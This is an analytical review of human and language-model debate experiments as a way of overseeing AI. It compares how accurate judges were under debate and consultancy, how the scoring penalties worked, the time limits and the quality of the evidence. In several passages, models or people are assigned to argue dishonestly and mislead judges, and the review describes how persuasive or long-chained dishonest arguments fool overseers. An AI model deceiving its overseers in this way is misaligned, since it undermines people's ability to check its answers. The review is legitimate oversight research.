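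Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80, which scores −0.32 before any penalty. Another round subtracts 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the pre-penalty score by at least that much. Raising the probability to about 0.83 would be just enough, since that scores −0.27.

The judge doesn't know which answer is correct and can't expect another round to increase their confidence in the answer they favour, because a judge who expected that should already be more confident. Another round may strengthen or weaken the judge's view, and it is worth requesting if either change would be large.

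A judge who is 80% confident, and is right 80% of the time at that level, has an expected score of

0.80 × log₂(0.80) + 0.20 × log₂(0.20) = −0.72.

If another round would move this judge to either 85% or 75%, with equal chances, the expected score becomes −0.71, a gain of 0.01 that is smaller than the penalty for the round. If the round would instead move the judge to 90% three times out of four and to 50% otherwise, the expected score becomes −0.60, a gain of 0.12 that is more than twice the penalty. The average confidence stays at 80% in both cases. The scoring rule therefore rewards judges for continuing when a decisive quotation may still appear, and for stopping when the debaters are only adding detail.

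Michael and colleagues settled on a penalty of 0.05 per round by considering a judge at 90% confidence, for whom a gain of 2 points is enough to offset it. They thought this would keep judges going until they were either very confident or quite sure that more rounds would not help. Judges still often stopped too early. The researchers suggest that the time and effort of another round also discouraged judges, which the penalty had not taken into account. For each extra round, a judge had to read about 1,300 more characters, write another question and perhaps come back on another day, and the reward was a slightly better place on a leaderboard.

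Under the same rule, many judges would have done better to answer 50% at the outset, which scores −1. The average score was lower than that in every condition except human debate. The penalty explains only part of this. Four rounds lowered a score by at most 0.20, so without the penalty the average in human consultancies would still have been about −1.04, no better than answering 50%, although judges picked the right answer 74% of the time.

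Overconfidence can produce such a result. A judge who always reports 95% confidence and is right 74% of the time scores −1.18 on average, before any penalty, because each mistake loses 4.3 points. With 84% accuracy, the same judge scores −0.75. Judges in all four conditions were overconfident when they reported 90% or more. Below that level, they tended to be overconfident in human consultancies and underconfident in human debates. Overconfident judges have less reason to give up points for another round, because they underestimate the expected gain.

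### Judges who stopped after one round

Michael and colleagues examined each human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong answer and tagged the causes, often several per session. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The judge had decided after a single round in 6 of the debates (25%) and 2 of the consultancies (8%). In another 2 debates and 1 consultancy, the judge had stopped immediately after switching answers.

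Stopping after one round is particularly risky in a debate, because neither opening statement answers the other. The judge has then seen two independent arguments with quotations, much like the judges in the single-turn study, but cannot check them against the story. If the judge in the debate about Pashkov had stopped at that point, they would have put 70% on the wrong answer. The two further rounds took 0.10 points off the score but raised its first term from −1.74 to −0.01.

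The researchers believe that both kinds of error would be easy to fix by requiring one more round or by rewarding correct answers more. This is plausible, but the error counts alone cannot establish it, because they leave out the judges who stopped after one round and were right. Judges got about 16% of all debates wrong. If they ended 38 of the 154 debates after one round, 6 mistakes among those would match that average. If they ended only 20 that way, the error rate would be 30%, compared with 13% for the longer debates.

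Even if judges who stopped early were wrong more often, that would not prove that stopping early caused their mistakes. Judges choose when to stop, as they did in the timed studies, and may stop after one round because the dishonest debater has found an unusually convincing quotation. Some of these judges might still have been convinced after three rounds.

Many mistakes also had causes that an extra round would not necessarily remove. In 11 of the 24 debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 9, the judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had already made. A judge who missed an argument might notice it if the debater repeated it, but reading the first round more slowly could help as much.

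Extra rounds could have improved accuracy in debates only slightly. Correcting all 6 of the one-round mistakes would have raised it from 84% to 88%, and correcting the 2 sudden switches as well would have raised it to 90%. If extra rounds had corrected half of these 8 mistakes without creating new ones, accuracy would have been 87%. To measure the real effect, researchers could require at least three rounds in a randomly chosen half of the debates and let judges decide when to end the others.

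### How strong is the evidence for debate?

The 10-point difference is only just significant, with a p-value of 0.04. Judges reached the correct verdict in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0 to 21 points. If judges had got one more debate wrong, the p-value would have been 0.06.

The experiment had four conditions, which can be paired in six ways, and Michael and colleagues report a significant difference in accuracy for only one pair. A strict correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0083. That is probably too strict here, because the paper is about the comparison between human debate and human consultancy. But the researchers developed the consultancy baseline only in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates, so they had not planned this comparison from the start. The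 evidence for a difference in the number of rounds is much stronger, with a p-value below 0.0001.

Two of the researchers had already published negative results on debate, which counts against the suspicion that the team was inclined to present any result as good news for it. Samuel Bowman had co-written both 2022 papers that found no benefit from debate, and Vishakh Padmakumar had co-written the two-turn paper. Both papers' titles state the negative result plainly. A more specific concern is that six members of the research team took part as debaters and judges. Everyone knew whether a session was a debate or a consultancy, and someone who expected debate to work might have unintentionally put more effort into the debates.

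The judges' skill varied widely. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged, while the others were right in 94 of 118, or 80%. The overall accuracy of 84% may therefore depend on who happened to be judging. This gap and the tags for inattention also suggest that careful judges could do considerably better. It is harder to see what a careful judge could have done differently in consultancies, because the missing evidence was often still in the story, which judges could not read.

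#### Changes during the experiment

Michael and colleagues did not randomly assign sessions to the conditions from a fixed pool of people and stories. They collected debates from February to August 2023, added consultancies in June and built GPT-4 into their platform in July. People joined and left during that time, some worked much faster than others, and several questions were debated more than once.

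To check whether a change of judges could explain the result, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates each judge's skill, both overall and in each condition. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct verdict in a human consultancy were about half those in a human debate. For a typical judge, this means 75% accuracy in a consultancy and 86% in a debate. The difference was again barely statistically significant (p = 0.0487).

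The researchers also checked whether judges' accuracy varied less within single stories and questions than across the whole experiment, as it would have if some stories had been much easier than others. It varied almost as much, so an uneven mix of stories probably did not produce the difference between debate and consultancy.

The model does not adjust for the date or for who was debating, although the debaters changed too. By June, many participants had months of practice at judging, which should have helped them in consultancies. But they had practised on debates and were still learning how to question a consultant. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

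### Language models as debaters

Michael and colleagues detected no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 argued, but their samples were too small to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-point advantage for consultancy to a 10-point advantage for debate, so it just includes a benefit from debate similar to the one in the human sessions.

GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It also seldom answered its opponent's points. As a consultant, it was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the correct one. They may have found it easier to catch a clumsy lie than to be sure the consultant wasn't lying.

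*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same design, withholding the story from judges, in a larger experiment with stronger debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges were online workers who earned $35 an hour and had passed a week of training and a week of tests. After the training phase, they did not learn whether their answers were right.

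| Help for the judge | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 56% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgements on 47 questions. The 60% figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, in which judges saw only the question and the two answers, so the gain from having any help is approximate. The 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy does not depend on that experiment. It matches the advantage that Michael and colleagues found with human debaters, which makes their borderline result more credible.

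#### Three rounds for everyone

Khan and colleagues fixed every session at three rounds, partly because Michael and colleagues had seen judges stop too early. Three rounds also give each debater time to criticise the opponent and then answer criticism. The debaters or consultant could write at most 900 words in total, which take about three and a half minutes to read at 260 words a minute.

Khan and colleagues report no time limit, but they mention over a thousand hours of judges' time and 6,476 judgements, including those made in training and earlier trials. If the hours cover all of these judgements, the average was more than nine minutes per judgement. This does not measure reading time alone, because judges also had to write an explanation for every answer and in some sessions waited 30 to 60 seconds for the model to produce each round. Still, the average suggests that they were not in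 much of a hurry.

Judges in half of the conditions could question the models between rounds, while the others read a finished transcript. In debates, questioning gave judges more to do but made no difference to their accuracy. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge who asks questions can direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear.

None of the 16 judges surveyed during the earlier trials said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Three quarters found debates easier to judge than consultancies. These answers fit the idea that an opponent does some of the judge's work.

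Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only with language models as judges, so it is unclear whether a fourth or fifth round would help people. In debates, extra rounds did not improve GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge and lowered the accuracy of weaker models. In consultancies, accuracy rose with the number of rounds, perhaps because asking repeated questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. If human judges behaved similarly, longer sessions would help them more in consultancy than in debate. However, language models have different weaknesses from human judges, including a preference for longer arguments.

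Another way to spend more human time is to have several people judge the same question, though six judgements take about six times as much work as one. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judgements of the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different debate about the question, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra arguments and quotations.

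#### Quotations without arguments

Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw only quotations, so their experiment cannot separate the value of the arguments from the value of the quotations. Khan and colleagues did test this, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Arguments seem to have given the dishonest side more opportunities to mislead.

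The single-turn study of 2022 had a similar result, as its human judges did slightly worse when they saw arguments as well as snippets. This suggests that debate's advantage over consultancy may depend a good deal on the opponent's choice of quotations, and 81% of the human judges in the survey said they relied mostly on quotations. However, GPT-4-Turbo is not a human judge, and Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because they considered them more natural for people to read.

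Khan and colleagues found that the most common problem in debates was the honest debater's poor choice of quoted evidence, which occurred in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. In 74% of the consultancies with a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the dishonest consultant. In either case, judges would not have seen the missing passages by thinking for longer.

### Later experiments with other tasks

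More recent experiments with human judges have moved away from long stories. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues on scientific and technological claims, debate improved judges' accuracy but consultancy did not. The reported percentages correspond to 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could improve with practice.

The contrast between the two formats is less certain than those results suggest. Debate judges started at 41.3% accuracy, about 10 points below consultancy judges, so they had more room to improve. After the sessions, debate judges were ahead by 57.6% to 48.8%, but that 9-point difference has a standard error of 7.6 points and could easily be due to chance.

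The debaters, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. A full debate of 600 words takes about two and a half minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed for non-fiction. It is about as long as the human debates about stories, but here no verified source text backed the arguments, and the judges could use some knowledge of their own.

Carro and colleagues compare their results with those of Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), who also studied whether debate can correct people's earlier beliefs. Human judges' accuracy rose more in Carro and colleagues' experiment, although it started lower.

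In another condition, Carro and colleagues gave judges extra time to discuss a debate after reading it. Groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion. They heard each other's opinions of the same arguments, but neither debater took part, so the judges could not ask for the evidence that another round might have produced.

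## What the studies show together about time, and why

Only the pilot compared time limits directly. The other studies in this table also differ in their judges, questions and pay, so a pattern in the time column may have another cause.

| Study | Time limit | Time used | Access to the story | Help | Comparison | Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, timed check | 45 seconds, 40 of them with the story | Unknown | Yes | None | Untimed readers | 4 | 48.2%, against 93.5% for a vote of three untimed readers |
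| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds, plus 30 to choose | Medians of 54 to 69 seconds | Yes | Snippets, or snippets and arguments | Passage only | 2 | 73.3% with snippets, 71.7% with arguments as well, 68.0% with the passage only |
| Parrish and colleagues, pilot | 60, 90 or 120 seconds | Unknown | Yes | As above | The other limits | 2 | A very small rise from 60 to 90 seconds, a slight fall at 120 |
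| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Five minutes for each of two judgments | Unknown | Yes | Snippets, arguments and replies | Snippets | 2, or abstain | 80.2%, against 81.9% with snippets |
| Bowman and colleagues | Five minutes | Unknown | Yes | Chat with a model | No help | 4 | 76.8%, against 48.6% |
| Michael and colleagues | None, but each extra round costs points | 2.7 rounds on average | Quotations only | Debate between people | Consultancy | 2 | 84%, against 74% |
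| Khan and colleagues | None known, three rounds | Perhaps nine minutes | Quotations only | Debate between language models | Consultancy | 2 | 88%, against 78% |

The single-turn figures cover the half of the questions whose wrong option had tempted both timed workers and untimed readers. The two-turn figures leave out abstentions and average over both judgments and both sets of bonuses.

### Two and four options on one scale

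Correcting for guessing puts both kinds of question on one scale, with chance at 25% for four options and 50% for two:

- Four options, no help: (48.6 − 25) / 75 = 31%
- Four options, with the model: (76.8 − 25) / 75 = 69%
- Two options, with snippets: (73.3 − 50) / 50 = 47%
- Two options, with snippets and arguments: (71.7 − 50) / 50 = 43%

The correction makes the kinds of help look less unequal. In raw accuracy, the model's help added more than five times as much as snippets did (28.2 points versus 5.3), but after the correction it added three and a half times as much.

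The correction assumes that judges either know the answer or pick at random from all the options, but real judges can often rule out some options. Suppose a judge can reject two of the four options but has no idea which of the other two is right. This judge gets 50% on the four-option question, or 33% after the correction. If researchers keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, the judge still gets 50%, but that becomes 0% after the correction. Parrish and colleagues and Michael and colleagues both chose tempting wrong options, so the correction probably makes their judges look less knowledgeable than Bowman and colleagues' participants.

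The correction does not change the share of wrong answers that help removes. The model removed 55% of wrong answers, and snippets removed 17%. Replacing consultancy with debate removed about 40% in both studies that hid the story. Adding arguments to snippets increased wrong answers by 6% at 90 seconds and 9% at five minutes, but both increases are small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Unaided readers at 45 seconds and at five minutes

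The bonuses that Pang and colleagues paid their timed workers are consistent with the reported accuracy of 48.2% on ordinary questions. Workers earned 20 cents for each correct answer, and their average bonus for ten questions was $1.03. Nine of the ten were ordinary questions, and the other was an easy one that tested whether workers were paying attention, which they got right 83.8% of the time. At those rates, a worker would average 5.18 correct answers and earn $1.04.

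Bowman and colleagues' unaided participants scored 48.6% with five minutes, compared with 45 seconds for the other unaided group. After correcting for guessing, both groups scored 31%. Single-turn judges who had 90 seconds with only the passage scored between 25% and 40%, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. At face value, these figures suggest that unaided readers gained nothing from the extra time.

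The participants differed, though. Pang and colleagues' workers were the 45 of 148 applicants who passed a test on a passage of about 3,000 words. Each of the 7,620 questions got five answers, so the workers averaged about 850 timed questions each, while Bowman and colleagues' participants did 100 without help. Bowman and colleagues also left out their fast reader, whereas Pang and colleagues removed workers only for doing badly. With the fast reader included, the five-minute average is 57%, almost the same as the timed workers' 58.4% in their last round. The results therefore show no advantage for five minutes over 45 seconds of practised searching, with or without the fast reader.

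The studies also paid people differently. A right answer raised a timed worker's pay for a question from 22.5 to 42.5 cents, while Bowman and colleagues paid their participants an hourly wage that didn't depend on whether they answered correctly.

The questions came from the same dataset, but the 48.2% accuracy probably includes the 12% of questions that Pang and colleagues later discarded, many because they were ambiguous or had no agreed answer. If the timed workers got only a quarter of those right, they got 51% of the rest right. They could also read the question before starting the clock, but that saved them only about 12 seconds on a question of average length.

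The 48.6% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only four people and 100 questions. Its standard error is 2.5 to 5 points, so the true accuracy of such readers at five minutes could easily be 55%. These results are compatible with a modest benefit from the extra time, but a large benefit is harder to reconcile with them unless the four participants were much weaker readers than the timed workers or stopped long before their time was up.

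Judges with snippets were right about 73% of the time with a 90-second limit, and 77% of the time with a five-minute limit if each abstention in the five-minute study counts as half a right answer. Parrish and colleagues had kept the better half of the judges for the five-minute study, which could account for the 4-point difference on its own.

Adding arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points when judges had 90 seconds and, by the same measure, by about 2 points when they had five minutes. Each study measured this effect on its own judges, so differences in skill and pay between studies matter less to the comparison. It gives no sign that written arguments become more useful when judges have longer to read them.

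### Could judges learn more by skimming?

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why debate might have helped their judges but not those in the two earlier studies. Their debates could continue for as long as the judge had doubts, the judge could question the debaters, and the judge could not see the story. They suggest that judges in the earlier studies, because they could see the story, skimmed it and largely ignored the arguments.

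The results fit this at first sight. Arguments brought no gain in either study that let judges see the story, while debate beat consultancy by 10 points in both studies that hid it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also mentions limited results from earlier work on tasks where debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Debate did no better there than having a model answer the questions. However, the judge in that work was the same model as the debaters, so the debaters had no advantage in ability either.

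But the two pairs of studies compared different things. Parrish and colleagues gave judges snippets from both sides, with or without arguments. In a consultancy, the judge loses the opponent's quotations as well as the opponent's arguments, so debate's 10-point advantage could come entirely from the extra quotations. Khan and colleagues' test with a language model as judge supports this reading, because the model did best with quotations alone even though it could not see the story. If arguments failed only because judges had access to the story, hiding it should have made the arguments useful.

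Judges in the single-turn study also paid some attention to the arguments. They were more likely to choose an option when its argument was longer, which would be unlikely if they had barely looked at it. Skimming the passage did not teach them very much, so good arguments could still have added a great deal. After correcting for guessing, judges with only the passage scored 36%, while untimed readers voting in groups of three scored 91% on the four-option version.

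The chat experiment is even harder to explain this way. Bowman and colleagues' participants could skim the same kind of story for five minutes, and the model's help still removed more than half of their mistakes. Access to the story can therefore make help redundant only when judges would learn more by spending the same time on the text.

### The time that help takes to read

Reading arguments and snippets leaves a judge less time for the story. Reading a full set takes up most of a 90-second limit, and several judges in the pilot complained about this when the limit was 60 seconds.

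The single-turn study gives the best evidence that this matters. Adding arguments to snippets lengthened the median judgment by only 3 seconds, so judges who read the arguments probably spent less time on the snippets, which were the part that helped. That could explain why accuracy fell slightly. It could also explain why judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them, if the arguments helped a little but spending less time on the snippets hurt about as much.

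On this account, the benefit should have appeared at five minutes. The original arguments and snippets take about 85 seconds to read, leaving more than three and a half minutes for the story, but the arguments still didn't help. In the pilot, judges who saw arguments had the most to read, so they should have gained the most from longer limits. Parrish and colleagues instead saw the largest gains among judges who had only the passage.

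The amount of reading is also a poor guide to how useful the help was. The six replies in the conversation about Dennis and the Jovian Chamber come to about 530 words, compared with 360 for the arguments and snippets about Si Pond, and typing the questions took time as well. People who used the model still gained far more than those who read arguments. Snippets come to about 200 words for a typical question, and judges who had them finished 15 seconds sooner than judges who had none. Help is worth reading when it replaces a longer search. A judge with 60 seconds may not have time to read an argument, but the five-minute result suggests that having time to read it would not have been enough.

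### Quotations that show where to look

Perhaps quotations helped because judges could check them in a few seconds, while checking an argument can mean reading a large part of the story. In the single-turn study, a judge could click on a snippet to see the passage around it. But to test the claim that the character Si Pond wanted only enough money for necessities, and that this showed humility, a judge would need to know much more about him.

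This fits the results from the three conditions of the single-turn study, in which snippets raised accuracy and arguments did not. It also fits the answers of 28 judges whom Parrish and colleagues surveyed after the two-turn pilot. Many said they relied on the snippets, more to rule an option out than to confirm one. Several also admitted to choosing the option with the more detailed case, but detail is a much worse guide when the other side can add it too.

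"Checking" meant different things in these studies. Bowman and colleagues' participants had to find out whether the model's quotations and claims were real. Judges in the debate studies did not need to check whether snippets were real, because the writers selected them by highlighting text in the story. A snippet gave those judges a place to look, or reliable evidence they could use without looking further.

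An experiment in the *QuALITY* paper shows how much the choice of passages can affect a language model's accuracy. Pang and colleagues gave models about 300 words from each text. When a program chose the sentences by comparing them with the question, the best model got 55.4% right. When the program used the correct answer instead, the best result was 78.3%, although on a different part of the dataset. A person could read 300 words in 69 seconds, within a 90-second limit.

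The second method reveals part of the answer, since the chosen sentences resemble the correct option more than the wrong ones. Its results are an upper limit on how much honest selection could help those models, and current models do much better with short extracts. But a debater defending the correct answer also selects passages with that answer in mind, in much the same way. The opponent does the same for the wrong answer, which makes the judge's task difficult.

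The amount of quotation matters less than who chooses it. Michael and colleagues found that consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters 3.5%, yet judges were less accurate in consultancies. They suggest that a consultant needs more quotations because the judge has no other reason to believe the consultant's claims. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when the opponent could refute it but doesn't. Arguments can therefore help a judge who doesn't check them, which the idea of quick checking leaves out.

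Quotations also help judges who cannot see the story, which quick checking does not explain. Khan and colleagues' model judge could not look up the context of any quotation, but it still did best with quotations alone. Quotations may help more when judges can check them against the story. Judges in the two-turn pilot had the same quotations before and after they could see the story, but Parrish and colleagues do not report the judges' accuracy at either stage.

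### One helper or two advocates

With the same five-minute limit, people who chatted with a model gained 28 points, while people who read arguments gained nothing. This is the largest contrast in the table. It may be because a debate gives half its space to a wrong answer, whereas the chat model made mistakes but nobody had told it to mislead.

Part of the difference arises because a model that is usually right helps even a judge who can't evaluate its reasons. The model got 59.2% of the questions right when asked directly, so participants could have gone from 48.6% to 59.2% by copying its answers. That would account for 10.6 of the 28.2 points they gained. Debate helps only if the judge can tell which argument is better, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

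Participants could not have gained the other 17.6 points by copying the model. They had to notice when it was wrong. This was probably easier because the honest model was not trying to make its mistakes hard to find, as human consultants were. In consultancies where the consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant was a person and 87% of the time when it was GPT-4. With roughly 40 or 50 sessions of each kind, this gap is about three standard errors. It suggests that judges' accuracy against a wrong answer depends heavily on the advocate's skill.

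Parrish and colleagues' writers had good reason to argue skilfully, since their bonuses were roughly four to five times as large for wrong options as for right ones. Bowman and colleagues' participants had no comparable incentive working against them.

Still, help can be useful even when part of it supports a wrong answer. Half of the snippets in the single-turn study supported the wrong option, yet snippets raised accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges did better with two advocates, one of whom was always wrong, than with a single advocate who was wrong half the time, so dishonest material did more damage when no one opposed it.

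The contrast with the chat experiment also exaggerates the harm from dishonesty, because the baselines differ. Bowman and colleagues compared the model's help with no help. Their participants used the model largely to find passages, which judges in the two-turn study already had in both conditions. The single-turn study allows a closer comparison, since some of its judges had no help. Judges there gained 3.7 points from snippets and arguments together, still far less than participants gained from the model. Honesty may explain some of this large difference, but so may the chance to ask questions, the longer time limit and the easier wrong options.

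### Claims that nobody answers

Debaters cannot reply to each other in single-turn debates, and in two-turn debates they cannot answer the replies. The writer defending the bounty hunters accused the other side of deception in the last turn, so the other side could not respond. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters have more reason to avoid false claims if another round is always possible, and that judges can then put more trust in the claims that survive the debate.

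The judges' mistakes lend this some support. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, and in 21% the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent. The researchers had also tried debates in which the judge took no part and which ended when both debaters agreed to stop. These often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how strong their case was, and some left judges with basic confusions.

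A proper debate needs more time than the earliest judges had. The statements in an average human debate take 2.3 minutes to read, so a judge with 90 seconds could not have finished them. A judge with five minutes could have, with about half of the time left for the story. The time limit may have affected the value of debate indirectly, by restricting researchers to debates too short to work.

The replies in the two-turn study are the main evidence against the idea that unanswered claims were the main problem in single-turn debates. Raters found that 85 to 90% of the replies clearly answered the argument they were meant to answer, yet judges who saw the arguments and replies were no more accurate than judges who saw no arguments. One reply might be too few, but if unanswered claims were the main problem, answering them once should have helped at least a little.

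Khan and colleagues' results also count against part of Michael and colleagues' account. Their debates had a fixed length of three rounds, so debaters knew which statement would be last, and judges still reached 88% accuracy. Letting judges ask questions did not change their accuracy in debates. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without an open-ended exchange with an active judge, at least when the story is hidden. Three rounds might be enough, or access to the story might matter more than the number of rounds. None of the experiments with human judges tested three rounds with the story available.

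Longer exchanges can also create problems. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates, mostly about physics puzzles, in which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that dishonest debaters could make arguments with a great many steps. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step was at fault. This was not a significant problem in the debates about stories. If it were, more time and more rounds would give the judge more to read without helping to settle the dispute.

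### Pay and habit

A longer limit cannot help judges who would have stopped early anyway. Most of the single-turn judges submitted before their 90 seconds ran out, and their pay gave them little reason to keep reading.

The timed workers in QuALITY probably used more of their time. They estimated that ten questions took 11 to 12 minutes, or 66 to 72 seconds each. Reading an average question and its options takes about 12 seconds, which leaves 54 to 60 seconds for a stage limited to 45. The estimates may be too high, and the workers also had to read instructions and click buttons, but the figures suggest that the limit cut them off on most questions. With a 90-second limit, the median judge who had only the passage stopped after 69 seconds. For people paid by the task, the limit may therefore stop mattering much once it is somewhere over a minute.

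This would explain the most puzzling result of the pilot. In the main single-turn study, the median time was 69 seconds with only the passage, 54 with the passage and snippets, and 57 with the passage, snippets and arguments. If the pilot judges worked at a similar pace, a 60-second limit would have cut off more than half of the judgments made without help and less than half of those made with it. Raising the limit to 90 seconds would have benefited judges without help the most, as Parrish and colleagues observed, and raising it to 120 would have done little for anyone. The arguments and snippets could have remained just as useful, because judges who had them would have been less likely to need the extra time.

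Pay explains only part of this. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour, and the judges still often ended debates too soon, perhaps because another round took effort. Effort could also explain why Bowman and colleagues' unaided participants, who had a tedious search and no bonus to earn, did no better than people given 45 seconds. If so, some of the 28-point gain came from the model making it less tiring to keep going.

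Judges stopping early cannot explain why snippets raised accuracy in the single-turn study and arguments did not, because the same judges worked for the same pay in all three conditions. The two-turn judges were more patient than the single-turn judges, but arguments helped them no more. They stood to gain more for being right and to lose money for being wrong, and in their pilot they spent a median of almost two minutes with the story after reading all of the help.
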